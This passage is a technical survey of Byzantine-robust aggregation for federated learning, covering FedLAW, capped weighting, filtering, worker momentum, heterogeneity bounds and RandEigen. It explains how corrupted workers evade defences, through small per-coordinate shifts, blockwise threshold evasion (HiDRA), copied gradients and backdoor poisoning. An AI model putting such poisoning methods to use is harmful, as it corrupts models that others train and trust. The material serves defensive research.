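‖g_w‖² = Σᵢ wᵢ‖gᵢ‖² − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖².

The main text of the FedLAW paper prints this identity incorrectly, with both signs reversed and without the factor of ½. If two workers, each with weight ½, send the same vector of length 1, the left side is 1 but the printed right side is −1. The appendix derives the correct version and uses it in the proof, so the misprint does not affect the theorem.

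The double sum, including the ½, equals the trace of the weighted covariance. FedLAW therefore favours gradients that agree with each other, as capped weighting does, but it measures their spread by the trace and also favours long gradients. Favouring long gradients is dangerous unless their length is limited. Suppose nine honest workers send 1, one corrupted worker sends −100, and the server averages nine of the ten. The honest average is 1. Including the corrupted worker gives (8 − 100)/9, or about −10.2, whose square is about 104 times as large, so the server includes the corrupted worker and moves in the wrong direction.

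Parsa and colleagues therefore assume that no corrupted gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The corrupted worker can then send no lower than −1 in this direction, which would shorten the average to 0.78, so the server drops the corrupted gradient. In practice, the server has to enforce the assumption by shortening long gradients to a fixed radius. The lengths of the honest gradients are unknown, so the radius may be too large to stop an attack or so small that it distorts honest gradients.

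### An error bound that grows with the number of corrupted workers

The theorem bounds the distance between the expected aggregate and the honest mean. Let H be the root-mean-square distance of the honest workers' expected gradients from their mean, and let Δ be the average difference between an honest worker's expected loss and the honest average. Leaving out some other non-negative terms, the bound is

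√(2f(Δ/γ + 2H²)) + 2fH/√(n − f).

The error bound in FedLAW's theorem depends on the number of corrupted workers f, not only on the fraction f/n. The terms in H alone add up to about 32H when 80 of 200 workers are corrupted, and about 103H when 800 of 2,000 are. The bound for the exact minimum of ‖C_w‖ is 2.83 honest standard deviations in both cases. The theorem guarantees that the aggregate points roughly the right way only if the honest mean is longer than FedLAW's error bound, which is demanding when that bound is 32 times the spread.

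Much of this growth seems to come from the proof rather than the method. One step of the proof replaces a corrupted gradient's squared distance from a single honest gradient with the sum of its squared distances from all the honest gradients the server kept. Using the average instead of the sum would replace the factor f under the square root with at most f/(n − 2f).

The dependence on reported losses is a more basic weakness. The server cannot check a loss on private data, so a corrupted worker can report zero to gain weight. The theorem for this case adds f/(n − f) times the average honest loss, divided by the learning rate γ, inside the bracket. The experiments use γ = 0.01, so this division multiplies the loss by 100.

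Parsa and colleagues suggest rejecting unusually low losses. A worker could still report a loss slightly below normal while sending a harmful gradient. Parsa and colleagues argue that such a worker may gain weight at first but will lose it as its gradient continues to differ from the others. In their test, the false losses delayed the worker's removal but did not prevent it.

### Experiments with FedLAW

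Parsa and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, using 200 workers, 10 to 40% of them corrupted. They placed the corrupted workers in groups that held mostly the same label. With 80 corrupted workers and the more uneven division of data, those workers held most of the training images for four of the ten classes.

The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST in that setting. In the backdoor attack, corrupted workers trained on images with a black square and random labels. In the double attack, half of the corrupted workers reversed their gradients and the other half later added noise to the model. In the last attack, "A Little Is Enough", they all sent the mean of the workers' updates, shifted in each coordinate by a small multiple of the standard deviation.

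| Attack | FedLAW | Best other defence | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 87.5 | 87.5 | 56.1 |
| Reversed gradients | 87.4 | 83.8 | 10.0 |
| Backdoor | 87.9 | 81.5 | 79.7 |
| Double attack | 87.5 | 85.5 | 68.3 |
| A Little Is Enough | 70.1 | 82.7 | 84.2 |

On CIFAR-10 with 40% corrupted workers and a more even division of data, FedLAW reached 70.5% under label flipping, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best alternative. Bulyan selects gradients with Krum and then combines them coordinate by coordinate. It was also the strongest competitor in three rows of the table, even though its theory requires fewer than a quarter of the workers to be corrupted.

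The last row is the exception, because there FedLAW scored 14 points below the plain average, which has no defence. The corrupted updates were all identical and lay close to the honest ones, so they could easily look like the most coherent group. FedLAW had to exclude at least 80 workers, and if it excluded honest ones, the corrupted workers' share of the weight rose above the 40% they had in the plain average. Parsa and colleagues call this attack inherently weak because its gradients nearly match the honest direction, and the plain average did lose little accuracy.

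FedLAW was also given the true number of corrupted workers in every run. When that number is unknown, the paper suggests starting with s = n and lowering it gradually. The comparison included medians, trimming, clipping and Krum, but no rule that minimises the spectral norm, so it does not show whether learning the weights from losses works better than choosing them from the spread of the gradients alone.

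## From the error of one round to the error of the trained model

In each round, the aggregate g_w differs slightly from the honest mean ḡ. Let Δ be an upper bound on this error, so that ‖g_w − ḡ‖ ≤ Δ at every model the server reaches. Corrupted workers can push the aggregate in the same direction every round, so the errors may not cancel over the many rounds of training. How far the errors can move the model depends on the shape of the loss.

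### Why progress stops near Δ

Let ℓ(θ) be the average loss of the honest workers. If they compute their gradients on all their samples, its gradient is ḡ. Suppose ℓ is L-smooth, which means that ḡ changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. The loss after a step can then exceed a straight-line forecast only by a term for the curvature:

ℓ(θ_new) ≤ ℓ(θ) + ḡ·(θ_new − θ) + (L/2)‖θ_new − θ‖².

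With a learning rate of 1/L, the server moves the model by −g_w/L. Substituting this and completing the square gives

ℓ(θ_new) ≤ ℓ(θ) − ‖ḡ‖²/(2L) + ‖g_w − ḡ‖²/(2L).

The middle term is the decrease in loss that an exact gradient would guarantee, and the last term, which is at most Δ²/(2L), accounts for the error in the gradient. The loss is therefore certain to fall if the length of ḡ exceeds Δ.

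Adding up this inequality over T rounds cancels all the losses in between. Since the loss cannot fall below its minimum ℓ*, the average of ‖ḡ‖² over the rounds is at most

2L(ℓ(θ₀) − ℓ*)/T + Δ².

The smallest squared gradient is no larger than the average, so the same bound applies to it, and Zhu and colleagues use this bound for non-convex losses. If a tenth of the workers are corrupted and the honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in their widest direction, minimising the spectral norm over the capped simplex gives Δ² = 0.5. With L = 10 and an initial loss 50 above the minimum, the bound is 1.5 after 1,000 rounds and 0.6 after 10,000, and it never falls below 0.5.

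The server cannot identify the round in which ḡ was shortest. It can return the model from the round with the shortest aggregate, but the guarantee is slightly weaker. After long training, ḡ has length at most about Δ in the best round, so the aggregate in that round has length at most about 2Δ. The aggregate in the round the server picks is at most that long, so the true gradient there has length at most about 3Δ.

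### The distance to the optimum

A λ-strongly convex loss curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, so it has a single minimum θ*. On a quadratic loss, an exact gradient step multiplies the distance from θ* along a direction of curvature c by 1 − c/L. Flat directions shrink slowest, by the factor 1 − λ/L. Zhu and colleagues use the slightly weaker factor 1 − λ/(L + λ), which holds for every smooth and strongly convex loss. The aggregation error adds at most Δ/L to the distance in each round, so

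‖θ_new − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(L + λ)) · ‖θ − θ*‖ + Δ/L.

Far from the optimum, the shrinking outweighs the added error. The two balance at a distance of Δ(L + λ)/(Lλ), which is at most 2Δ/λ because λ cannot exceed L. After T rounds the distance is therefore at most

(1 − λ/(L + λ))ᵀ · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + 2Δ/λ.

With L = 10, λ = 1, Δ = 0.71 and a starting distance of 100, the bound on the distance from the optimum is 2.3 after 50 rounds and 1.42 after 100. Further training hardly lowers it. Some error can remain however long training continues, though the bound overstates how much. If corrupted workers always shift the aggregate by 0.71 along the flattest direction, the model stops where the honest gradient cancels the shift, 0.71 from the optimum.

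If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, gradient descent does not correct errors along flat directions, so the model's distance from θ* can grow by Δ/L in every round. Zhu and colleagues therefore stop after L‖θ₀ − θ*‖/Δ rounds, when the distance has at most doubled. The loss then exceeds its minimum by O(Δ‖θ₀ − θ*‖).

### How much data the workers need

A model with a low loss on the workers' own samples may still do badly on new data. Zhu and colleagues assume that all honest workers draw samples from one distribution, and they measure Δ from the expected gradient over that distribution instead of from ḡ. Their only assumption about the spread of the gradients is that the covariance of a single sample's gradient has spectral norm at most σ². A worker's gradient averages m samples, so its covariance has spectral norm at most σ²/m.

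The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and σ. The example uses ε = 0.1, d = 100, and 1,000 workers with 1,000 samples each. Multiplying these errors by 2/λ gives the distance to the optimum of a strongly convex loss.

| Aggregation rule | Order of the error | Example | Proven breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | √(εd/m + d²/(nm)) | 0.141 | 1/2 |
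| Capped multiplicative weights | √(ε/m + d²/(nm)) | 0.100 | 1/3 |
| Filtering | √(ε/m + d²/(nm)) | 0.100 | 1/2 |
| Either of the last two with a stricter stopping threshold, or with bucketing | √(ε/m + d/(nm)) | 0.014 | not determined |
| Lower limit for any method | √(ε/m + d/(nm)) | 0.014 | 1/2 |

The term ε/m comes from corruption. More data per worker reduces it, but adding workers does not if the corrupted fraction stays the same. The term d/(nm) is ordinary sampling error, which would remain even if every worker were honest. It is the larger term whenever there are fewer corrupted workers than coordinates, as is the case for almost any neural network.

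The extra factor of d in the middle rows comes from reusing the same samples in every round. The model in round 50 depends on those samples, so a bound that holds with high probability at one fixed model may not hold there. Zhu and colleagues therefore need a bound that holds at every possible model at once. They cover the parameter space with a fine grid, whose number of points grows exponentially with d, and make the failure probability at each point small enough that the sum over all points stays small. This replaces log(1/δ), where δ is the failure probability, with a quantity of order d. An error bound that contains d·log(1/δ) then grows to order d², while one that contains d + log(1/δ) stays of order d. The stricter threshold gives a bound of the second kind, but the proof leaves the constants unspecified, so nobody has shown that the rule works for every ε up to one half.

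Yin and colleagues' own analysis of the median has ε in place of √ε, which is better for small ε. But it requires extra assumptions about the skewness or tails of each coordinate, and its constant can contain the factor √d.

### Why no method can beat this rate

Zhu and colleagues prove the lower bound by choosing a loss that reduces training to estimating a mean. If the loss is the squared distance between θ and a sample, the server can learn only the average of a worker's samples from that worker's gradient. The server learns nothing new from later rounds because they repeat this information.

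Suppose that every sample is zero under one distribution, while under a second a sample is occasionally very large, just often enough that a fraction ε of the workers hold at least one such sample. With m = 100 and ε = 0.1, about one sample in a thousand equals 10σ under the second distribution, so its mean is about 0.011σ. When a tenth of the workers send non-zero averages, the server cannot distinguish honest workers sampling from the second distribution from corrupted workers when the first is the true one. The two means differ by about a third of σ√(ε/m).

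This limit applies however much computing power the server has. The paper left open whether one efficient method can achieve both the best rate and a breakdown point of one half.

### Bucketing

Bucketing applies a robust rule to the average gradients of randomly chosen groups of workers, much like the grouping used with secure aggregation. Averaging first reduces the effect of rare extreme gradients, which is how Zhu and colleagues remove a remaining factor of log d from the rate.

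The drawback is again a higher corrupted fraction. Suppose 20 of 1,000 workers are corrupted. The theorem uses about 2f groups, here 40 groups of 25, and about 40% of them would contain a corrupted worker. But the rule that the theorem applies to the averages has settings for only 10% corruption. Guaranteeing that at most 10% of the groups contain a corrupted worker takes about ten groups per corrupted worker, or 200 groups of five. In the paper's experiments, the bucketed versions did worse than the plain ones.

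*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses the same step for a different purpose. If almost half the honest workers send −1 and slightly more than half send 1, the true mean is near zero, but Krum and the medians return 1. Averaging within random groups mixes the two values. With groups of s workers, the expected squared distance between two honest averages falls by a factor of s, but the corrupted fraction can rise by a factor of s.

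Averaging workers in random groups helps Krum and the medians, because their coefficient κ stays large even when few workers are corrupted, but it worsens the bound for capped weighting. Even if groups of s divide the variance by exactly s, the bound on the squared error rises from 4ε/(1 − 2ε) to 4ε/(1 − 2sε) times the original variance. With ε = 0.1 and groups of two, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The reduction in spread also depends on the shuffle, which can put similar workers together. Nearest-neighbour mixing, proposed by Allouah and colleagues, involves no randomness and leaves the number of vectors at n.

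### Small errors that accumulate

Gradients from small random batches are noisy, so corrupted workers can send wrong gradients that look like ordinary noise. Karimireddy and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that any method that uses no information from earlier rounds leaves an error of order εσ²/λ in the loss, however long training runs, where σ² is the variance of the batch noise. The theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when the workers' names are reshuffled in each round. This includes the medians, Krum and trimming, as well as filtering and capped weighting if the server recomputes the weights from the current gradients alone.

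The proof compares two training problems that look identical to such a server. Take 100 workers, one parameter and σ = 1.

- In the first problem everyone is honest. Each worker sends θ − 5 with probability 4% and θ otherwise. The expected gradient is θ − 0.2, so the optimum is 0.2.
- In the second problem every honest worker sends θ, so the optimum is 0. Up to 24 workers are corrupted, and in each round about four of them send θ − 5.

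The corrupted workers can copy the random number of shifted gradients from the first problem, which practically never exceeds 24. The server receives the same collection of numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is at least 0.1 from one of the optima. The optima are close together here because the loss is steeply curved. If the gradients were 0.01θ and 0.01θ − 5 instead, the optima would be 20 apart.

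Four shifted gradients among 100 are unremarkable in a single round, but over many rounds they become suspicious if the server records which worker sent each gradient. In the first problem, every worker's average shift after 100 rounds is −0.2, give or take 0.1. In the second, the honest workers' average shift is exactly 0, while the corrupted workers' is about −0.83, even if all 24 take turns sending the shifted gradients.

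### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues put this memory in the workers. Each honest worker keeps a running average, called its momentum, and sends that instead of its latest gradient:

new average = (1 − β) · current gradient + β · previous average.

The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. It eventually reduces the variance of independent noise to (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the original, but it does not reduce a constant bias from a corrupted worker.

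This helps because the error bound for capped weighting is proportional to the honest standard deviation. With β = 0.9 the noise has about 5% of its original variance, and with β = 0.99 about 0.5%. The part of Δ that comes from batch noise therefore falls by factors of about 4 and 14. The noise covariance shrinks by the same factor in every direction, so its spectral norm and trace also fall by that factor.

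Momentum has a cost, since the average includes gradients from earlier models. The learning rate has to be low enough that those gradients are still relevant, and the proof ties the two together by setting 1 − β to 8L times the learning rate. As the planned number of rounds T increases, the learning rate falls and the averages grow longer. The average squared gradient then falls on the order of

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + ε)).

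This tends to zero, so the error from noise has no floor. With 25 workers, the bracket is 0.04 if none are corrupted and 0.24 if five are, so reaching the same accuracy with five corrupted workers takes about six times as many rounds. A variant that also corrects each average for the change in the model improves the rate from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3).

Memory helps only if the corrupted workers stay the same. If a different group could be corrupted in every round, the two problems above would again be indistinguishable, and the lower bound would apply to every method. A server can register workers in advance to make it harder for attackers to change identity.

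Zhu and colleagues explain that the vanishing error is compatible with the limit of √(ε/m) they prove, because the settings differ. In the momentum analysis, workers draw new, independent samples in every round, so the data per worker grows with T. A worker with m fixed samples can average away the noise from its random batches, but its average then approaches the gradient on those samples, which still differs from other workers' gradients.

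### Honest disagreement

Averaging over time cannot remove lasting differences between workers' datasets. If a few workers' gradients consistently point in a different direction from the rest, those workers may be honest and have unusual data, or they may be corrupted and imitating such workers. Their past behaviour cannot be used to tell which, because it is consistent over time in both cases.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the disagreement with two numbers, G and B. At every model, the average squared distance of the honest workers' full gradients from ḡ must be at most

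G² + B²‖ḡ‖².

G measures the disagreement left at the optimum, where ḡ is zero. B allows the disagreement to grow when ḡ is large, as it does even in simple regression problems. For example, one worker's data may give the gradient θ and another's the gradient 0. Their mean is θ/2 and their variance is θ²/4, so no fixed limit on the variance holds for every θ, but the bound with G = 0 and B = 1 does.

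A rule with coefficient κ has Δ² = κ(G² + B²‖ḡ‖²). Putting this into the earlier inequality for one step cancels part of the progress, and the bound on the smallest squared gradient becomes

2L(ℓ(θ₀) − ℓ*)/((1 − κB²)T) + κG²/(1 − κB²).

The second term does not depend on T. If κB² reaches 1, the aggregation error may be as large as the gradient, and the guarantee no longer holds.

With the smallest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the floor is fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f), and it is finite only when

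ε < 1/(2 + B²).

Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than this, apart from constants. Beyond that corrupted fraction, no guarantee is possible. Below it, for strongly convex losses, no algorithm can guarantee a loss closer to the minimum than

(1/(8λ)) · fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f).

For ten workers with B = 1, this is 0.018G²/λ when one is corrupted, 0.063G²/λ when two are and 0.375G²/λ when three are.

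A simplified version of their construction shows why the breakdown point falls below one half. Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter, θ, and three are corrupted. Three workers' losses are lowest at θ = 0, three others' are lowest at θ = z, and all six have the same curvature. The remaining four workers' losses don't depend on θ, so they always send zero. The honest optimum is 0 if the three workers at z are corrupted, and z if the three at 0 are. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so in at least one of them its error is at least z/2, and z can be arbitrarily large. The four neutral workers are honest, but their gradients don't show which group is corrupted. In either case G = 0 and B² = 4/3, which gives a breakdown point of exactly 0.3.

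The exact minimum of ‖C_w‖ has κ = 4f/(n − 2f), so the same argument guarantees convergence only for ε below 1/(2 + 4B²).

| B | No algorithm has a guarantee at or above | The exact capped minimum has one below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.026 |

These limits can be severe. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L/λ − 1 is always large enough, where L is now the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss. With L/λ = 100, this gives a breakdown point of 0.5%. Real data may have a much smaller B. Capped weighting depends on the spread in one direction rather than the total spread, so G and B can also be smaller when measured that way.

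### Convergence results from 2026

Ruan and colleagues bring noise and heterogeneity into one analysis, which covers any rule with a finite κ. Without momentum, the average squared gradient approaches a floor of order

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²).

Momentum removes σ² from the error floor, leaving κG²/(1 − κB²). With or without momentum, the part of the error that depends on training time falls as 1/√T for non-convex losses, so momentum lowers the floor but does not make the error approach it faster.

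They also prove that no lower floors can be guaranteed from κ alone. The proof uses an artificial rule that always makes the largest error κ permits, in a direction that harms training. A real rule with the same κ may do better. For capped weighting, the gap between the two results is small because its κ is within a factor of four of the smallest possible.

Their experiments on handwritten digits separate the two causes. Seventeen workers, all honest, trained a classifier with Krum, the trimmed mean and two medians. When the workers had very different data and used large batches, momentum made almost no difference, and all the rules did worse than the plain average. When the workers had similar data and computed each gradient from a single image, momentum brought the rules close to the plain average.

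The same pattern appears with Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum matrix before each step. According to *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), momentum reduces the noise terms in the error bound, but tuning the momentum or the learning rate cannot remove the term that comes from fixed differences between workers. The paper does not show that this term is as small as possible for Muon.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* treats the problem as ordinary optimisation with a faulty gradient. The squared error of a robust aggregate is at most κG² + κB²‖ḡ‖², and optimisation theory already has results for gradients whose error has a fixed part and a proportional part. By a standard result, gradient descent on strongly convex losses reaches the floor of Allouah and colleagues up to a constant, as long as ε is sufficiently far below the breakdown point. This requires no record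 of who sent what in earlier rounds. Such a record is necessary against noise, but it does not improve the order of the floor caused by heterogeneity.

Gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/λ, while accelerated methods, which reuse earlier steps to speed up training, need only about √(L/λ). With this approach, the paper proves that an accelerated method can reach the same floor, but it tolerates a smaller proportional error. For L/λ = 100 and the worst possible B, ignoring constants, gradient descent tolerates about one corrupted worker in 100 and the accelerated method about one in 1,000. Earlier analyses of accelerated methods allowed at most one in 10,000.

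The floor also vanishes when G = 0, which happens if one model fits every honest worker's data perfectly. This can occur when a model has more parameters than it needs. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had already proved convergence to the exact optimum in such cases.

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, get a similar effect by letting workers' models differ. Each worker fits its own final layer to its own data, and the server robustly aggregates only the gradients for the layers that all workers share. If some set of shared layers suits every honest worker, the honest gradients for those layers agree at the solution even though their final layers differ. The remaining error then shrinks with more rounds and more samples per worker. The proof assumes that such shared layers exist, that κ is small enough, and that workers draw fresh data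 in each round and fit their final layers exactly.

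## Attacks on capped weighting and the experimental record

The guarantees for training depend on how far corrupted workers can move the aggregate in one round. If the server finds the exact minimum of ‖C_w‖, this distance is at most 2√(f/(n − 2f)) honest standard deviations, or 1.15 when a fifth of the workers are corrupted, as in most published tests. Some attacks are designed to exceed this limit, while others stay within it and move the aggregate in the direction that does the most harm.

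### Very distant vectors

Huge vectors ruin a plain average, but a server that measures spread can easily find them. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, tested an attack that other researchers had designed against the trimmed mean. In the 20 rounds they ran, filtering and capped multiplicative weights gave all of the attack's vectors zero weight, so the attack caused no error.

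The server removed the corrupted vectors one by one and had to find a new direction of largest spread for each, which made training too slow to finish. The error bound still holds in such cases, but it does not limit how much computation an attacker can force the server to do.

### Shifts inside the honest spread

"A Little Is Enough" is the attack under which FedLAW did worse than the plain average. The corrupted workers all send the honest mean plus a small shift in every coordinate. How well the spectral norm reveals the attack depends on the number of workers.

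Suppose 20 of 100 workers are corrupted, the model has a million parameters, and honest gradients have standard Gaussian noise in each coordinate. If the corrupted vectors are shifted by 0.2 in each coordinate, they are 200 from the honest mean, while honest gradients are about 1,000 from it, each in a different direction. Weighting only the honest workers gives a spectral norm of about 12,500. Giving the corrupted workers the most weight the cap allows, 25%, lowers it to about 9,400, because each honest gradient then counts for less. A server that minimises the spectral norm therefore keeps all the corrupted workers, and the aggregate moves by 50.

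The error is within the bound of 129, so the guarantee holds. It is also less than half the sampling error of the honest mean, about 112. But sampling noise changes direction from round to round, while attackers can repeat the same shift. With far more workers than coordinates, the spectral norm would reveal the same shift, as in the earlier example of an attack on the median.

### Reversing a small gradient

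In inner-product manipulation, corrupted workers send vectors that point against the honest mean ḡ to change the direction of the aggregate. If the aggregate also points against ḡ, the training step raises the loss.

If Δ is the largest possible aggregation error, the inner product of the aggregate with ḡ is at least ‖ḡ‖(‖ḡ‖ − Δ), so the aggregate cannot be reversed as long as ḡ is longer than Δ. To reverse the aggregate with a quarter of the weight, corrupted vectors must be more than three times as long as ḡ, which adds at least 3‖ḡ‖² to the weighted variance. This increase is easy to detect early in training, when ḡ is long. Near the end it can be hidden by the variation among honest gradients, but by then the loss is close to the level at which progress is no longer guaranteed anyway. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, inner-product manipulation lowered accuracy by less than five points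 when the defense was filtering or multiplicative weights.

### Copies of an honest worker

Corrupted workers can also send copies of one honest worker's vector, which gives that worker's data too much influence. No test on the vectors can distinguish the copies from the original, even with records from earlier rounds.

In the earlier example with ten gradients on a line, two corrupted workers copied an honest gradient's value of 2 and caused an error of half the standard deviation of the honest gradients.

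Copying the most unusual honest worker can be less effective. If seven honest workers send 0, one sends 8 and two corrupted workers copy the 8, the server minimizes variance by keeping the seven zeros and a single 8. Their average equals the honest mean, whichever of the three 8s the server keeps.

### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image. The error bound limits the distance between the aggregate and ḡ, but not the model's behaviour on triggered images. Honest workers have few or no such images, so their gradients do little to counteract small, steady updates that train the backdoor.

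Many existing backdoor attacks send large updates, which a server can detect. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) tested two such attacks on two image datasets with a fifth of the workers corrupted. The backdoor worked on 20 to 35% of triggered images when the server used a plain average, and on 3 to 14% when it used filtering. Lee and colleagues say that attacks which barely shift each update are outside the scope of their defence.

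### Filtering and capped weights under six attacks

Zhu and colleagues ran the main comparison of these methods with older rules. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothing, and divided the training images at random among 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted. Each worker trained a small convolutional network on its own images for five passes and sent the server the change in its model.

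The six attacks were inner-product manipulation, one attack designed against Krum, one against the trimmed mean, and three that plant backdoors or cause chosen mistakes. Filtering and capped multiplicative weights did well under all of them, while each of the nine older rules failed under at least one:

- Krum, and the version of Bulyan based on it, lost accuracy under the attack designed against Krum.
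- The trimmed mean failed under the attack designed against it and under model poisoning, which aims to make the model misclassify chosen inputs.
- The coordinate-wise median and the other two versions of Bulyan also failed under model poisoning.

Filtering does not seem to fully stop model poisoning. When Lee and colleagues later repeated that attack, it succeeded 30% of the time against filtering, 10% against multiplicative weights and 100% against the plain average.

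These tests favoured the spectral methods in two ways. All the workers had similar data, and the operator supplied a limit on the honest variance, which the server would not normally know. The tests also omitted the "A Little Is Enough" and copying attacks.

### Why splitting the gradient weakens the guarantee

Zhu and colleagues split the gradients into blocks of 1,000 coordinates and ran their aggregation methods on each block separately, because they found that the spectral norm of the full covariance took too much computation.

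A worker can then have a different weight in each block, and if each of K blocks has an error of e, the whole aggregate has an error of e√K.

A network with 320,000 parameters has 320 blocks, so its total error can be about 18 times the error in one block. Since K is d/1,000, the error grows with √d, as it does for the coordinate-wise median, but is about 32 times smaller.

Splitting the gradient into blocks also hides attacks. Suppose the honest variance is 1 in every direction, and a fifth of the workers send vectors that are two standard deviations from the honest mean in every block. With equal weights, this adds 0.64 to the variance in each block, which a cautious threshold would allow. Over the whole gradient, the same vectors are about 36 standard deviations from the mean and add 205 to the variance.

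If the server minimised the spectral norm exactly in each block, the extra factor in its error bound would be at most √(n − f − 1), or 8.9 with 80 honest workers, because the block norms sum to at most the trace of C. But the experiments used the same fixed variance threshold for every block, regardless of how much the honest workers' gradients varied within it. The error that such thresholds allow keeps growing with the number of blocks.

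Choudhary and colleagues' HiDRA attack keeps the spread in every block just below the threshold and pulls all the blocks against the direction of training. Within a single block it reaches an error of order √ε, so the known bounds for filtering can be improved by at most a constant factor. Over all the blocks, the measured error grew with √d almost exactly as predicted.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when the server used filtering in blocks and 20 of 100 workers were corrupted.

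| Data | Parameters | Attacker sees every gradient | Attacker sees only its own workers' gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. Accuracy fell just as much with multiplicative weights on the first two datasets, and that method was too slow to test on the third. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST still fell by 74 percentage points when only 5% of the workers were corrupted.

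Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational problem is inherent to any aggregator with a dimension-independent bound. They construct inputs for which one can compute the direction of largest variance from any such aggregator's output in about nd further operations. Aggregating those inputs therefore can't be much faster than finding that direction, which they say takes on the order of d³ operations to do exactly or n²d to do approximately.

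With few workers, however, a computation of order n²d is practical, and a server that works from the inner products between gradients does not need to split the gradients. For 100 workers and 320,000 parameters, computing the inner products takes about three billion multiplications, which a graphics processor does in a fraction of a second. HiDRA therefore shows a weakness of splitting rather than of filtering itself. Neither Choudhary and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested filtering on whole gradients this way.

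### RandEigen

RandEigen, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, also avoids splitting. It first compresses each gradient with a random projection, which multiplies the gradient by a random matrix and approximately preserves the distances between gradients. For their image models, about 1,250 numbers per worker are enough. The server then repeats three steps:

1. It finds the direction of largest spread among the compressed gradients.
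2. It removes each gradient with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that direction, so the furthest one always goes.
3. It stops when the largest variance has practically ceased to change, or after 2f rounds.

The result is the plain average of the remaining original gradients. The stopping rule needs no threshold, so the operator doesn't have to know the honest variance. RandEigen also has no weight cap. If it removes more than f workers, each remaining worker has a weight above 1/(n − f).

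The next table gives accuracy in per cent with a fifth of the workers corrupted. The image tests used 100 workers and 100 rounds. For the last row, 20 workers trained BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, for 20 rounds to classify short texts as positive or negative.

| Data | No attack, plain average | HiDRA, RandEigen | HiDRA, filtering in blocks | HiDRA, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
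| MNIST | 94.5 | 93.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 76.8 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Text (BERT) | 94.5 | 92.7 | 43.7 | 44.8 |

Without an attack, RandEigen lowered performance by at most about two points. It also worked against the other attacks in the study, and on images it continued to work until about a third of the workers were corrupted. But HiDRA was built to exploit fixed thresholds, which RandEigen does not have, and the study did not include an attack designed against RandEigen's stopping rule.

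RandEigen took about 2.4 seconds per round on the image models, compared with about 37 seconds for filtering in blocks. The BERT timings are harder to trust because the paper lists the same filtering times for BERT and MNIST, to the hundredth of a second, both without an attack and under HiDRA, although BERT has about 500 times as many parameters.

The proof covers corrupted fractions below 1/12 and bounds the expected error by

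√20 · (2/ε + 2) honest standard deviations.

This bound does not depend on d, but it is large and grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.05 it is 188, while the bound for the exact minimum of ‖C_w‖ is 0.47. The experiments, which go well beyond ε = 1/12, are better evidence for RandEigen than its theorem is.

### Which method first reached near-linear time

Lee and colleagues present RandEigen as the first aggregator with a dimension-independent error bound and a running time close to nd. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson instead credit Dong, Hopkins and Li with reaching near-linear time in 2019, using matrix multiplicative weights. Zhu and colleagues had also said that this method, and another from 2019 by Cheng and colleagues, could reduce the running time to about nd. The comparison in the RandEigen paper includes neither method.

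The 2019 work established this running time in theory before RandEigen did. RandEigen's developers make a narrower claim, that their method combines this speed with a stopping rule that does not need the variance of the honest gradients, and they ran it in neural-network training. Choudhary and colleagues doubted that the older methods were practical. They give the running time of Cheng's method as nd/ε⁶, which is a million times nd at ε = 0.1, and they say that the analysis of Dong's method requires the number of corrupted directions to be known.

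Near-linear time matters most when there are many workers. RandEigen's projection takes about 1,250 multiplications for each coordinate of each gradient, while the inner products take n, the number of workers. With 100 workers, the inner products need about one-twelfth as many multiplications and give exact scores.

### When only the labels are wrong

Robust rules can do worse than a plain average if corrupted workers follow the protocol and only their labels are wrong. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) is based on the fact that wrong labels can change a gradient only by a limited amount. If no poisoned gradient is further than A from ḡ, the error of the plain average is at most εA. With 10% of the workers poisoned, this bound is smaller than the exact capped minimum's bound of 0.71 standard deviations if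 A is below about seven honest standard deviations.

For softmax regression, a simple classifier, Peng and colleagues prove a limit on A that depends on the inputs and the number of classes but not on the labels. When each worker holds a single class, honest gradients differ from ḡ about as much as poisoned ones do. In that case, no algorithm that treats workers alike can improve on the plain average by more than a constant factor.

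The experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned, and small models for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The plain average was the most accurate rule when each worker held one class. When workers held similar data, it did clearly worse than the robust rules in softmax regression. In another test with very uneven data, it was the best rule at every rate of label flipping, including zero. Part of its advantage therefore arises because robust rules lose accuracy on such data even without an attack.

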